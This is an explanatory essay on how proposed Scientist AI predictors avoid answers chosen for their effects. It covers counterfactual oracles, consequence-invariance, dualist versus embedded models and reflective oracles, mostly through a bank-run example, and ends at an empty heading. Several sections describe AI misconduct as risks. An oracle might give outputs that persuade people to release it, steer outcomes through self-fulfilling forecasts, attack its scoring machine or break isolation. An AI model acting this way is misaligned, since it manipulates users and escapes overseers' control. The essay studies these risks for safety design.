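# How Scientist AI designs keep a predictor's answers from depending on their own effects

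## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that models the world and reports how probable statements are, without acting on goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers, and their actions can change the event being predicted. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. The designers of a Scientist AI therefore have to define a correct answer in such cases and make sure that training does not teach the system to choose answers for their effects.

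A bank shows the difficulty in numbers. A regulator asks a forecasting system whether a certain bank will fail this month. If the system announces nothing, the chance of failure is 0.4. If it announces a probability q, some depositors take their money out, and the chance becomes

f(q) = 0.4 + 0.4q

The figures are imaginary, and real depositors would hardly follow a straight line, but a straight line is easy to check by hand.

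The obvious answer is 0.4, but announcing it makes it wrong, because depositors react and the chance of failure rises to f(0.4) = 0.56. Across a hundred such banks with the same announcement, about 56 would fail instead of 40. Announcing 0.56 instead does not help much, since the chance then rises to f(0.56) = 0.624, and announcing that gives about 0.65. Each correction removes 60 percent of the remaining error, so the figures approach 2/3 without reaching it. This is the solution of q = 0.4 + 0.4q, and the only answer that is still correct after people have heard it. Lower announcements turn out too low and higher ones too high. Announcing 0.9, for instance, produces a true chance of 0.76.

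A number with this property is called a consistent prediction, or fixed point. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask that the answers a Scientist AI releases be consistent in this sense. Each figure should still be the system's estimate once that estimate accounts for the effect of releasing it. In their example, a price forecast should agree with how the market would move on seeing it. They also note that a question may have several consistent predictions or none, and small changes to the bank example produce both cases. Suppose depositors ignore any figure below one half and panic at anything higher, so that the chance of failure is 0.1 after a low announcement and 0.9 after a high one. Then 0.1 and 0.9 are each correct if the system announces them. Suppose instead that the central bank rescues any bank whose published figure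 reaches one half. The chance of failure is then 0.2 after such an announcement and 0.8 after a lower one, so no announcement is correct.

Publishing an accurate prediction can do harm even when it is the only consistent one, as with the original bank. If no prediction is published, the bank's chance of failure is 0.4. Publishing the correct prediction of 2/3 raises that chance to 2/3, or about 27 more failures per hundred such banks.

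### Being right and having a stake

A forecast that can affect its own outcome raises two problems that people often discuss as one. The accuracy problem is which number is the right answer. The steering problem is whether training has given the system a reason to prefer answers that have certain effects.

A system can have the accuracy problem alone. For example, a system trained on decades of bank records from a time when nobody published forecasts would announce 0.4 and be off by 16 percentage points. Nothing in the system favours bank failure or survival, and a printed table of historical averages would have the same error.

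The steering problem can also occur when the forecast is accurate. A trading firm that bets against banks might run many versions of a forecasting system and keep whichever earns it the most. The surviving version announces 2/3. That figure is accurate, and an auditor who compared the system's forecasts with what happened would find no fault, but the firm's selection favoured that announcement because it sets off a bank run. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a simpler example, in which a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes his forecast correct by throwing the match.

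When only one prediction is consistent, an honest system and a steering one may well publish the same number, so readers cannot tell them apart by the number alone. Their answers can differ when several predictions are consistent, as with the bank for which 0.1 and 0.9 are both correct. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded that even a purely predictive AI might in effect get to choose among such self-fulfilling predictions. They were even more worried about a system built to maximise its long-run accuracy, since a good way to do that is to make the world more predictable.

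Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a dilemma in *The Scientist AI*. An estimator that ignores its own influence risks systematic error, but one that accounts for it may acquire an incentive to make its estimates come true. In the bank example, a system that can report only 0.4 has no information about the effects of its announcements, while one that can find 2/3 has the whole curve f. That curve shows how many failures each announcement would lead to, which is information a manipulator would want. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2026 that predicting an answer's consequences is like making any other prediction, and that danger arises only when something selects answers for their consequences. This distinction seems sound in the trading firm example, where the curve made the damage possible but the firm's bets caused it. Whether a training process can maintain the distinction in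 practice is much harder to establish.

### What a Scientist AI is

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this work, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In November 2026 LawZero was still building the system, so most of what follows describes a design.

The 2025 version has two parts. A world model generates theories, meaning causal explanations of the data, and gives each a weight based on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Ten extra bits of description divide a theory's starting weight by 1,024. An inference machine answers questions by taking a weighted average over the theories. Suppose the evidence leaves two explanations of the bank's accounts. One involves ordinary bad loans, has weight 0.75 and implies a 0.2 chance of failure. The other involves concealed fraud,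 has weight 0.25 and makes failure certain. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4, which is the bank's chance of failure when nobody announces anything. Much ordinary training would allow a model to put all its weight on one explanation and answer 0.2 or 1. Averaging over every possible theory would take far more computation than any machine can do, so a neural network learns to approximate the result.

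In the 2026 version, the trained part is the Predictor, written Q. It takes a question with its context and returns a probability. In LawZero's example, it assigns 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Developers train the Predictor towards the posterior, the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a prior (the starting weights) and a fixed dataset. The dataset distinguishes what people said from what is true. If a bank's chairman says the bank is solvent, the dataset records that the chairman said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the bank is solvent. The posterior can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad, but it is an attractive target because the prior and the data determine it completely, regardless of which outcomes would be desirable.

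The scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor that selects the questions for it and determines what to release to users. The released answer can therefore differ from the Predictor's internal estimate. The scaffold withholds an answer altogether when a check called the guardrail, which uses the Predictor itself, finds that releasing the answer would raise the risk of a named harm too much.

Given the system's intended uses, people will almost certainly act on its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) names two uses, speeding up research and checking what other AI systems are about to do. One research question that Fornasiere and colleagues imagine is whether a drug will treat a lung disease. The answer cannot change what the molecule does in a lung, but it can easily determine whether anyone pays for the trial, and so whether the drug ever reaches a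 patient. When the system checks another AI, its answers are meant to change events. If the Predictor gives a high probability that a piece of code will do damage, the operator blocks the code and prevents the damage. A forecast can therefore defeat itself as well as fulfil itself, and the wording of the question matters. "This code will do damage" becomes false once the operator steps in, but "this code would do damage if it ran" remains true.

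### Seeing the needle fall and pushing it

How a system should treat its own answer depends on a distinction from the study of causation, between observing a value and setting it. Suppose storms come on 20 percent of days, and a barometer's needle drops before 90 percent of storms and on 10 percent of other days. Someone who sees the needle drop should raise the chance of a storm from 0.2 to about 0.69. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm is still 0.2, because air pressure didn't cause the drop. The push may still have other effects, such as leading a neighbour who sees the dial to bring in the washing.

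When we see the needle drop, we condition on the drop, which means we update our beliefs about both its causes and its effects. Pushing the needle down is an intervention, which researchers write as do(needle = low). After an intervention, we update our beliefs about the effects of the needle's position but not about its usual causes.

An announcement about the bank can be treated as evidence or as an intervention. Suppose a well-informed system announces 0.9 for 80 percent of fraudulent banks and 10 percent of honest ones. An outsider who hears 0.9 should raise the chance of fraud from 0.25 to about 0.73, since the figure is evidence about what the system found in the accounts. Someone who asks what *would* happen if the system announced 0.9 is asking about an intervention, in which somebody sets the announcement to 0.9 whatever the accounts contain. The chance of fraud then stays at 0.25,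 and the announcement changes only what the depositors do. The curve f describes interventions throughout, so f(0.9) = 0.76 is the chance that the bank fails after somebody sets the announcement to 0.9.

Confusing the two would let a hypothetical answer vouch for itself. A system that conditioned on its own possible 0.9 would mark up the chance of fraud on the strength of an announcement that nobody had made, and the high figure would then look better founded than it was. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requirement in the 2026 design. When a question contains do(released answer = q), the Predictor may change its probabilities for future events and must leave those for the past alone. In that notation a consistent prediction for the bank is a q for which

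q = Q(the bank fails | do(released answer = q))

### Four devices

Researchers have tried four ways of keeping a predictor's answers from depending on their own effects, and the bank separates them fairly well.

The oldest method is to have the system estimate how likely the bank is to fail in a world where the estimate affects nothing, perhaps because someone deletes it at once. The answer is 0.4. Early proposals scored a question-answering system only when nobody had read its answer, while the 2025 design uses direct questions about such worlds, which can be called no-influence queries. This method leads to the error from the start of the bank example. The estimate of 0.4 is right for the imagined world, but the real chance of failure is 0.56 as soon as the regulator publishes it.

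A similar approach leaves the system out of its own model. The model contains depositors, loans and regulators but no forecaster, so it also gives 0.4, without any special wording in the question. Such a model may not be accurate about everything else, particularly once the data begin to reflect the system's forecasts.

The 2026 design instead models the release of an answer as an intervention. The scaffold can query the Predictor for the chance of failure under different possible announcements, recover the curve, and find the correct answer, 2/3. This deals with the accuracy problem if the Predictor gets the hypothetical cases right, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as an open problem. But releasing the correct answer would triple the odds of failure, from 2 to 3 up to 2 to 1, so the design also needs a guardrail.

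The remaining device keeps consequences out of training. Under what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, no reward, ranking or choice among candidate Predictors may depend on the effects of their released answers. This rules out the trading firm's method, in which the profits from a run on the bank decided which version of the system was kept, but it does not by itself determine whether to report 0.4 or 2/3 for the bank.

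## 2012–2021: Scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

Researchers were looking for safe ways to use question-answering machines well before anyone proposed a Scientist AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even in this narrow design. An engineer can cut an oracle off from networks and machinery, but its answers still have to reach somebody. The oracle can therefore still affect the world through a reader who sells shares, closes a bank or gives the machine more access because of an answer.

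In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which at least one possible output would eventually persuade people to release the oracle, and release would bring the highest possible reward. An oracle that is good at getting reward would then give that output in response to any question. Nobody knows how easily a very capable system could manipulate its users, and they reasoned that a design that works in the worst case should also work in milder ones.

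An oracle can cause harm by making its own prediction come true, even without escaping or planning more than a week ahead. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system gets a perfect score for accuracy.

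### The erasure scheme

A designer could switch the oracle off after every answer and destroy the answer before anyone saw it. Manipulation would then gain nothing, but neither would accuracy, and the oracle would be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle hides only a small random share of the answers, and those are the only ones that earn a score. It works as follows:

1. A user asks about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later. For the bank, F is 1 if it fails this month and 0 if it survives.
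2. The oracle gives an answer, o, which nobody has seen yet.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, say 1 percent.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. The automatic system keeps a copy, waits to find out F, and pays the oracle according to how close the answer came.

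The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

If ε is the chance of erasure and E is the event that it happens, the expected reward is ε times the expected score given E, because the reward is zero in all other cases. Changing ε scales the expected reward but does not change which answer is best. The best answer is the expected value of F given E. A forecast can change what it forecasts if someone reads it, but this expected value does not depend on the answer o, because nobody reads o when an erasure happens. The oracle therefore cannot increase its reward by choosing an answer that would change the outcome.

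For the bank, the chance of failure when nobody reads a forecast is 0.4. The expected squared error after an erasure is

0.4(1 − o)² + 0.6o² = (o − 0.4)² + 0.24

which is smallest at o = 0.4. An oracle that answered 0.9 to start a bank run would raise its expected error from 0.24 to 0.49 in the erased cases and gain nothing from the run in the others. The random device has to ignore the state of the bank, or an erasure would itself be evidence about the accounts.

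### A correct forecast for a different world

The oracle answers 0.4, and 99 times in 100 the regulator publishes the answer, which raises the chance of failure to 0.56. The published answer is then too low, and training never corrects it because the oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer. This scoring removes any reward for steering the outcome, but it does not prevent the extra failures that publication causes.

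Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did read it, the company made 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 unread, with a published forecast of 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. It could not have reached zero on both, because the only published forecast that would come true for this company is 10.5. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic well but is a weak test of manipulation, because a network that turns a company's number into a profit figure has no model of its readers.

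How much the gap matters depends on the question. No forecast changes the date of an eclipse or what a molecule does in a dish, so for such questions the answer is the same in both worlds. Comparisons can survive even when the figures do not. Suppose a second bank has a 0.2 chance of failure when nobody announces anything, and its depositors react just as the first bank's do. Publishing 0.4 and 0.2 produces true chances of 0.56 and 0.28. Both forecasts are too low, but the regulator still knows which bank to inspect first. (If the second bank's depositors were far more nervous, even the order could change.)

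When users ask for a warning, they may want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks generally want self-defeating predictions. In the bank example, no announcement is correct because the central bank steps in when the announced chance of failure reaches one half. If the bank's chance of failure is 0.8 when nobody announces anything, the counterfactual oracle's answer of 0.8 is still useful, because the central bank learns from it what would happen without a rescue.

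The scheme works poorly for events that happen only because of the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The lung drug that Fornasiere and colleagues imagined has this problem. If nobody will pay for a trial without a favourable forecast, nobody will run one when the forecast is erased, and the automatic system will have no result to score the forecast against.

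Users can sometimes get round this by committing in advance to what they will do after an erasure. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask, gives the example of a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if the answer is erased, paying both for a year and comparing their work. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a rival. If 1 percent of answers are erased, the funder would have to fund two random teams about one time in a hundred, which seems tolerable in return for the other 99 answers.

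Several contest entries proposed using the oracle for work that people would have done anyway. In one, the oracle would predict which posts would rank highest on an AI safety forum if nobody saw its answer. In another, it would predict the message that users would most want to send back to themselves after a week without an answer. In both cases, people have to do the work themselves if the answer is erased, but otherwise the oracle saves them time.

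Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. Its score depends on what happens after people read the answer, so it can still score well by making a self-fulfilling prediction. They recommend asking it questions whose best answer stays the best once people have heard it. Whether the bank will fail would be a poor question, because the chance of failure is 0.1 after a low forecast and 0.9 after a high one. The oracle could answer yes or no and would probably be right either way.

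### Incentive without ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind later gave the argument for the counterfactual oracle a graphical form in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). In their diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and special symbols mark a system's decisions and rewards. They say a system has an incentive to influence something if being able to set it would raise the highest reward the system could expect. They proved that such an incentive can exist only when a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward, after removing any observations that cannot help the system decide. The system can influence something when a chain of arrows leads from its decision to that thing.

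In an ordinary question-answering system, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world, and from there to the reward. The system has both the incentive and the ability to make its forecast come true. The counterfactual oracle breaks this chain in a different place depending on the toss of a biased coin:

| Coin | What people do | Reward | Incentive to influence the world | Ability to influence the world |
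|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Read the answer | Always 0 | No | Yes |
| Tails | Leave the answer unread | 1 if correct, −1 if not | Yes | No |

When the coin lands tails, the oracle still has an incentive to make its forecast come true, because it would score better if it could set a share price to match. But it cannot influence the price, since nobody reads the forecast.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the same idea as a single diagram of two worlds, which they call a twin network. One is the real world, where people read the answer and may act on it. The other is a hypothetical world where nobody reads it, and the reward depends only on that world. The answer can change the real share price, but that change doesn't affect the reward.

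The diagrams help mainly by making the assumptions easy to check. They model the system as choosing its answers to maximise reward, and they are accurate only if they include an arrow for every way an answer could affect the reward.

### Erasures that happen only in a model

Holtman's version of the oracle uses two models: a learning world, which describes the real situation, and a planning world, in which it works out what to answer. The oracle can only display text on a screen, and in the planning world people always see a blank screen instead. It finds the answer that best predicts what happens after a blank screen, then displays that answer to real people, so nothing is ever erased in reality.

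This again gives 0.4 for the bank. The regulator now receives every answer, since no months are erased. But the oracle has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, and the real records contain no blank screens. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures supply such records. Holtman suggests using earlier occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, records from a day when the screen showed a rainfall forecast give some evidence of how depositors behave without a bank forecast.

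That seems a reasonable substitute, but it changes what the user has to trust. In the original scheme, the answer is actually erased, the bank then fails or survives, and the oracle loses reward if it was wrong. In Holtman's, the quality of the answer depends on how well a learned model handles a situation that has never occurred. Both versions also have a problem if people who get no answer ask another oracle, because the world in which the first oracle's answer goes unread then contains the second oracle's forecast.

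### Learning from one answer in a hundred

An oracle that learns only from erased answers learns slowly. Suppose it estimated the failure rate of similar banks by counting how many had failed. With 100 scored cases, the standard error would be about five percentage points, and if 1 percent of answers were erased, collecting those cases would take about 10,000 forecasts. Erasing answers more often would speed up learning, but users would lose more of the answers they asked for.

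Several methods could ease the shortage of scored answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke let many questions share one erasure and sum their scores to get the reward. A thousand forecasts erased in the same month give a thousand scores, but if a recession hits every bank at once, those scores provide much less information than a thousand independent cases would. An oracle could also start with ordinary training on old records and use erasures only to keep up with changes. The zero rewards for published answers contain no information about accuracy, so it would be sensible to leave those cases out of training.

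Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already considered a closely related scheme that he called counterfactual oversight, in which people label a random subset of a system's cases and train the system on those labels. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he expects that a sophisticated learner, which can also use unlabelled data, would need so few labels that supplying them would not be a decisive obstacle. He gives no measurements to support this judgement about future systems.

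Drawing on Christiano's essay, Dai (2019) argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the oracle is a fairly ordinary form of supervised learning, which means training on questions paired with correct answers, called labels. On this reading, an erasure means that the current question has joined the training set. The label comes from events that the oracle's answer could not affect, and the oracle keeps learning for as long as people use it.

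I would put the weight of Dai's observation on the labels.

 

If an answer cannot affect its own label, training cannot reward it for making itself come true, with or without an erasure device. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that a system trained on independent labels answers as if its answer had no effect, even when it does. For the same reason, training a bank forecaster on old records does not reward it for steering outcomes, but the records go out of date. Training it on what happens after its forecasts are published would keep it current but also reward self-fulfilling predictions. Random erasures provide fresh labels without rewarding such predictions.

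Christiano stresses a second benefit of random selection. The training cases are chosen after the system has answered, so a system that cannot predict the choice cannot behave well only on those cases. This guarantee covers the system's answers but not their effects. The oracle gives 0.4 whether its forecast is erased or published, and the score on an erased forecast does not reflect the run that publishing it would have started.

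### Caring only about the current question

The incentive argument assumes that the oracle tries to do well on one question at a time. An episode begins when a question is asked and ends with the score or the shutdown. In the discussion under Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, a reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with a message persuading people to release it. Sooner or later somebody reads the message, and the oracle, once released, collects as much reward as it can. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so an oracle that maximises its reward within the episode gains nothing from the message. The reader asked whether this simply assumed a cooperative machine. Armstrong answered that designers choose the reward, and can define it for each episode separately and train the oracle one episode at a time.

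Whether training would produce such an oracle is less clear, and commenters on Dai's post argued about it. One commenter, Ofer, described a training method that scrambles all of a model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. Each step depends only on the current episode. Over a long run, though, the models that survive are those that keep succeeding, which a model can do by making its future questions easier. Christiano replied that this method optimises total performance, and that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. Ofer came to agree that the argument did not apply to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps that reduce its error.

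Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, still worried that training might produce models that optimize across more than one episode, even if nothing in the training rewards them for it, because such models might be simpler or easier to find. Dai doubted this for a counterfactual oracle trained by gradient descent. An oracle that gave a less accurate answer now to get an easier question later would raise its current error, and training should push against that. Neither of them had an experiment to settle the question.

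Ordinary decisions about which oracle to keep could bring the problem back, even with a suitable algorithm. Suppose a regulator tries two oracles and keeps the one with the better record on published forecasts. For the original bank, the counterfactual oracle announces 0.4 and has an average squared error of about 0.27, while an oracle that announces 2/3 has an error of about 0.22. The regulator would discard the counterfactual oracle even though it worked as intended. Repeated over many versions, that choice would favour systems whose answers come true once people have read them, much as the trading firm's profits did.

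Alex Turner, a safety researcher who also commented on Dai's post, questioned whether an erased answer is fully cut off from the world. A physical machine has to store the answer and compute its score, and a sufficiently capable system might find an answer that interferes with that machine. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes it run arbitrary code. Dai replied that a simple comparison between a stored answer and a label should be much harder to attack than a human reader. That is convincing when the answer is a single number such as 0.4, but less so for the contest entry about forum posts. In that entry, a machine-learning model would have to judge whether two long texts were similar, and the entrant conceded that the oracle's output might attack that model.

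Dai then found a problem that a more secure scoring machine would not fully solve. Even a system whose goal is to match the true label, not to falsify its score, could try to change the label by breaking out of its isolation. Designers seem to need a system that minimises its error on the assumption that it cannot influence the label, even if it can. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and was unsure whether training could produce one.

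## 2019–2026: Can an accurate world model leave itself out?

One idea for getting the kind of system Dai wanted is to build one that does not know it is part of the world. People who suggest this can mean three different things, and they often support one with arguments for another.

In the strictest version, the model contains nothing that represents the machine making the forecast. In a looser version, the model includes a machine in the regulator's office that publishes figures about banks, but does not identify it as the machine doing the modelling. A shopper is in this position when he watches a man on a security screen without realising that he is that man. In a third version, the system may have a full model of itself, but its users ask about a hypothetical world that its answers do not affect. Holtman's blank screen works like this, and so does the 2025 Scientist AI design, in which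 the system is instructed to treat its own computations as external to the world it describes.

For the bank, leaving the forecaster out or setting it aside gives 0.4, but a model with an unmarked forecaster can arrive at 2/3. So if machine-learning models have no sense of self, that is a reason to expect an unmarked forecaster, but not to expect that the model will ignore the forecaster's influence. A powerful model would surely find out that it exists, which counts against leaving the forecaster out, but it could still answer a question about a world without itself, much as a journalist can discuss how an election would have gone without her newspaper.

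### The dualist reply

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of AI agents, started much of this debate with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a prediction machine. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer is not really separate from the event it predicts. The chance of the event given the prediction is then the chance of an event given itself, which is one. If that were right, any prediction would count as certain once the machine made it.

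John Maxwell replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) that a learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. The machine's model of the world may include a thing called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to forecast well, but it would take special code to single that thing out for special treatment, which Maxwell called an "ego". Without such code, the model contains an unmarked forecaster, one that isn't identified as the machine itself. Maxwell called the machine a dualist, after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

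Maxwell also had an answer to the engineer. While the machine is still working out its prediction, it cannot use that prediction as evidence, because it does not have it yet. To look for a self-fulfilling answer, the machine would also have to check whether an answer would still be true after people had read it, and plain prediction does not include that check. Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who thinks that Acme's shares will still be overvalued in a month, then notices that publishing this would make investors sell. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it.

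Evan Hubinger thought that training would produce an ego anyway, because it favours simple models. A predictor that had learned about itself would hold the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its world model. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler. Maxwell objected that a compression program such as zip is not especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that training simplifies the model, not the data, and that nearly all the prediction machinery in a network like GPT-2 comes from training. They did not reach agreement. Hubinger seems right about where the duplicate would be, but merging the two copies saves little unless the self-model is detailed. A bank forecaster that has learned only that it publishes a figure every month has almost nothing to merge.

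Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced much of the disagreement to the training data. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained on outcomes that had already been recorded would probably end up a dualist. But if developers scored it on what happened after each prediction, training would favour a version that takes its own influence into account, and the developers might still think they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

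### A machine whose forecasts come true

Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a problem with the dualist machine. A system can learn that a certain machine's forecasts "always seem to come true" without knowing that it is that machine.

In the bank example, suppose the system's records show that the machine in the regulator's office is reliable. About 30 percent of the banks to which it gave a 30 percent chance of failure did fail, and its other figures were similarly accurate. The regulator now asks about a new bank. The system reasons that the machine will publish some figure q, that the depositors' reaction will make the chance of failure 0.4 + 0.4q, and that the machine is usually right, so q must equal 0.4 + 0.4q. The system reports the only solution, 2/3, the regulator publishes it, and it is correct. The system does not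 have to recognise the machine as itself to reason this way.

Maxwell describes the same process as revising a story. The system drafts a future in which the trusted machine forecasts X, works out that this forecast would lead to X′, changes the forecast to X′, and repeats until nothing needs changing. In a more detailed version, Maxwell concedes that the revisions might not always settle. He argues that a good search would still tend to find a story in which the trusted forecast comes true, because such a story would be among the most plausible. The same would hold if the trusted machine were separate from the system.

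When several predictions would each come true if made, the system's beliefs about the machine can decide which one does. A commenter called Bunthut won Maxwell's prize, $110 with interest, for an example of this. In the example, a system believes that the metal box on its user's desk always picks the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. A low figure would make the user neglect the records and switch to paper, which would require paperclips. The system therefore expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling figure. The system is itself the box, so by reporting that figure as its own estimate, it makes the forecast come true.

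The bank for which 0.1 and 0.9 are both correct is a simpler example. A system that believes the regulator's machine always publishes the higher consistent figure will report 0.9, and the bank will probably fail. If the system instead believes the machine always publishes the lower one, it will report 0.1, and the bank will probably survive. Later evidence will support whichever belief the system holds. Neither system has any preference about whether banks fail, but the first causes about 80 more failures per hundred such banks.

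The problem remains even when the model leaves the forecaster out, if the training data still respond to the forecasts. Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple example in the comments on Maxwell's first post. Each round, a machine predicts which of two outcomes, A or B, will happen. A prediction of A comes true 99 percent of the time, and a prediction of B always comes true. The machine models outcomes as unaffected by its predictions, estimates how often each one occurs, and predicts each one that often. If it predicts B half the time, B happens in 50.5 percent of rounds, so its estimate of B's frequency rises slightly. Kosoy argues that it ends up predicting B every time.

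As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking what would happen if people ignored the predictions of the machine and of any other highly accurate predictor. This is harder with a system that does not know which machine it is, because it cannot follow an instruction to ignore "your own" predictions. Users would have to describe the machine from outside, for example by asking what would happen if nobody read the figures that the regulator's office publishes.

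### No room for a complete copy

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, leaves itself out of its model of the world. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program ℓ bits long a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. It rules out the programs that don't match its observations, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. A computer could run any one of these programs, but no computer could run AIXI, because AIXI has to consider all of them. So none of the worlds it considers can contain AIXI.

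Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such a reasoner dualistic and contrast it with an embedded one, which is part of the world it models and smaller than that world. They argue that an embedded system cannot hold a complete model of its world, because the model would have to include the system in every detail. A machine with a thousand bits of memory, for example, would need all of them to record its own state and would have none left to record anything about the depositors.

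Leaving the predictor out of its own world model makes the model simpler, but it also makes every hypothesis the predictor considers false. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian reasoner in this situation is still guaranteed to make predictions that are not much worse over time than those of its best hypothesis. But its probabilities may be badly calibrated, the weights it gives its hypotheses may swing back and forth forever, and it may be wrong about hidden quantities and about what causes what.

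The last two errors would be serious for a system meant to explain things. Suppose the regulator has published a 0.4 chance of failure for hundreds of banks like the original one, and 56 percent of them have failed. A model that leaves out the forecaster must attribute the extra failures to something else. If its only explanations are bad loans, with a 0.2 chance of failure, and concealed fraud, which makes failure certain, it can match the record only by raising the probability of fraud from 0.25 to 0.45. It will then wrongly attribute fraud to many honest bankers, and its next announcement, 0.56, will still be too low.

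A predictor that tries to include everything in its model has a different problem. Maxwell's first post describes one that infers that its own next prediction matters and so simulates itself, and the simulated predictor then does the same. In the follow-up, Maxwell worked out what might happen if the innermost copy ran out of memory and crashed. Without a forecast from that copy, the next one up would give the bank a 0.4 chance of failure. Each layer above would correct for the effect of publishing the figure from the layer below, so with enough layers the forecast would come close to 2/3, even though no layer was looking for a consistent answer.

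### Doing the opposite

Even with unlimited memory, a machine could not predict everything that responds to its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate.

The computing version is a small device that queries a predictor about whether the device will output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Even if the predictor has the device's full source code and unlimited time, any definite answer will be wrong, only because the device reads the answer before it acts.

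In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano restored consistency by letting an oracle answer some questions at random. The oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?" It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if they are equal. For the contrary device, with p set at one half, the oracle answers yes half the time. The device then outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold, so the random answer is allowed. They proved that an oracle of this kind exists for all such questions at once, including questions about machines that consult the same oracle.

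The example of the bank that the central bank rescues has nearly the same structure. A reflective oracle asked whether the chance of failure is above one half would answer by tossing a fair coin. A yes leads to a rescue and a 0.2 chance of failure, and a no leads to a 0.8 chance, so the average is exactly 0.5. But once the regulator reads a yes, the chance of failure is 0.2 and the oracle's answer is wrong. The randomness makes the oracle consistent for someone who does not yet know how the coin landed, so it does not help a regulator who has read the answer.

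Fallenstein and colleagues also showed that agents using such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium of a game has an oracle that produces it, so when there are several, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. The bank example is ambiguous in the same way, since it has two consistent predictions and a proof that a consistent prediction exists doesn't determine which one a forecaster should give.

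Meulemans and colleagues at Google built on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents' hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, rather than only its surroundings as in AIXI, so each agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. Using reflective oracles, they construct agents that always give some starting weight to the true universe. They show that these agents' predictions approach the truth and that several such agents can predict one another consistently.

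They also prove that a starting preference for short descriptions always makes an agent's own behaviour informative about its surroundings, because one program can describe two similar machines more briefly than two separate programs could. This gives Hubinger's argument some support in an ideal setting. The same preference also leads the agents to treat their own actions as evidence. Such an agent cooperates when it plays against an exact copy of itself, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The 2026 Scientist AI design rules out this kind of reasoning about released answers by representing them as interventions inside the model.

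None of these agents could run on a real computer. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the need for unlimited computing power as the main limitation of AIXI with reflective oracles, and a serious one.

### A rough model is enough

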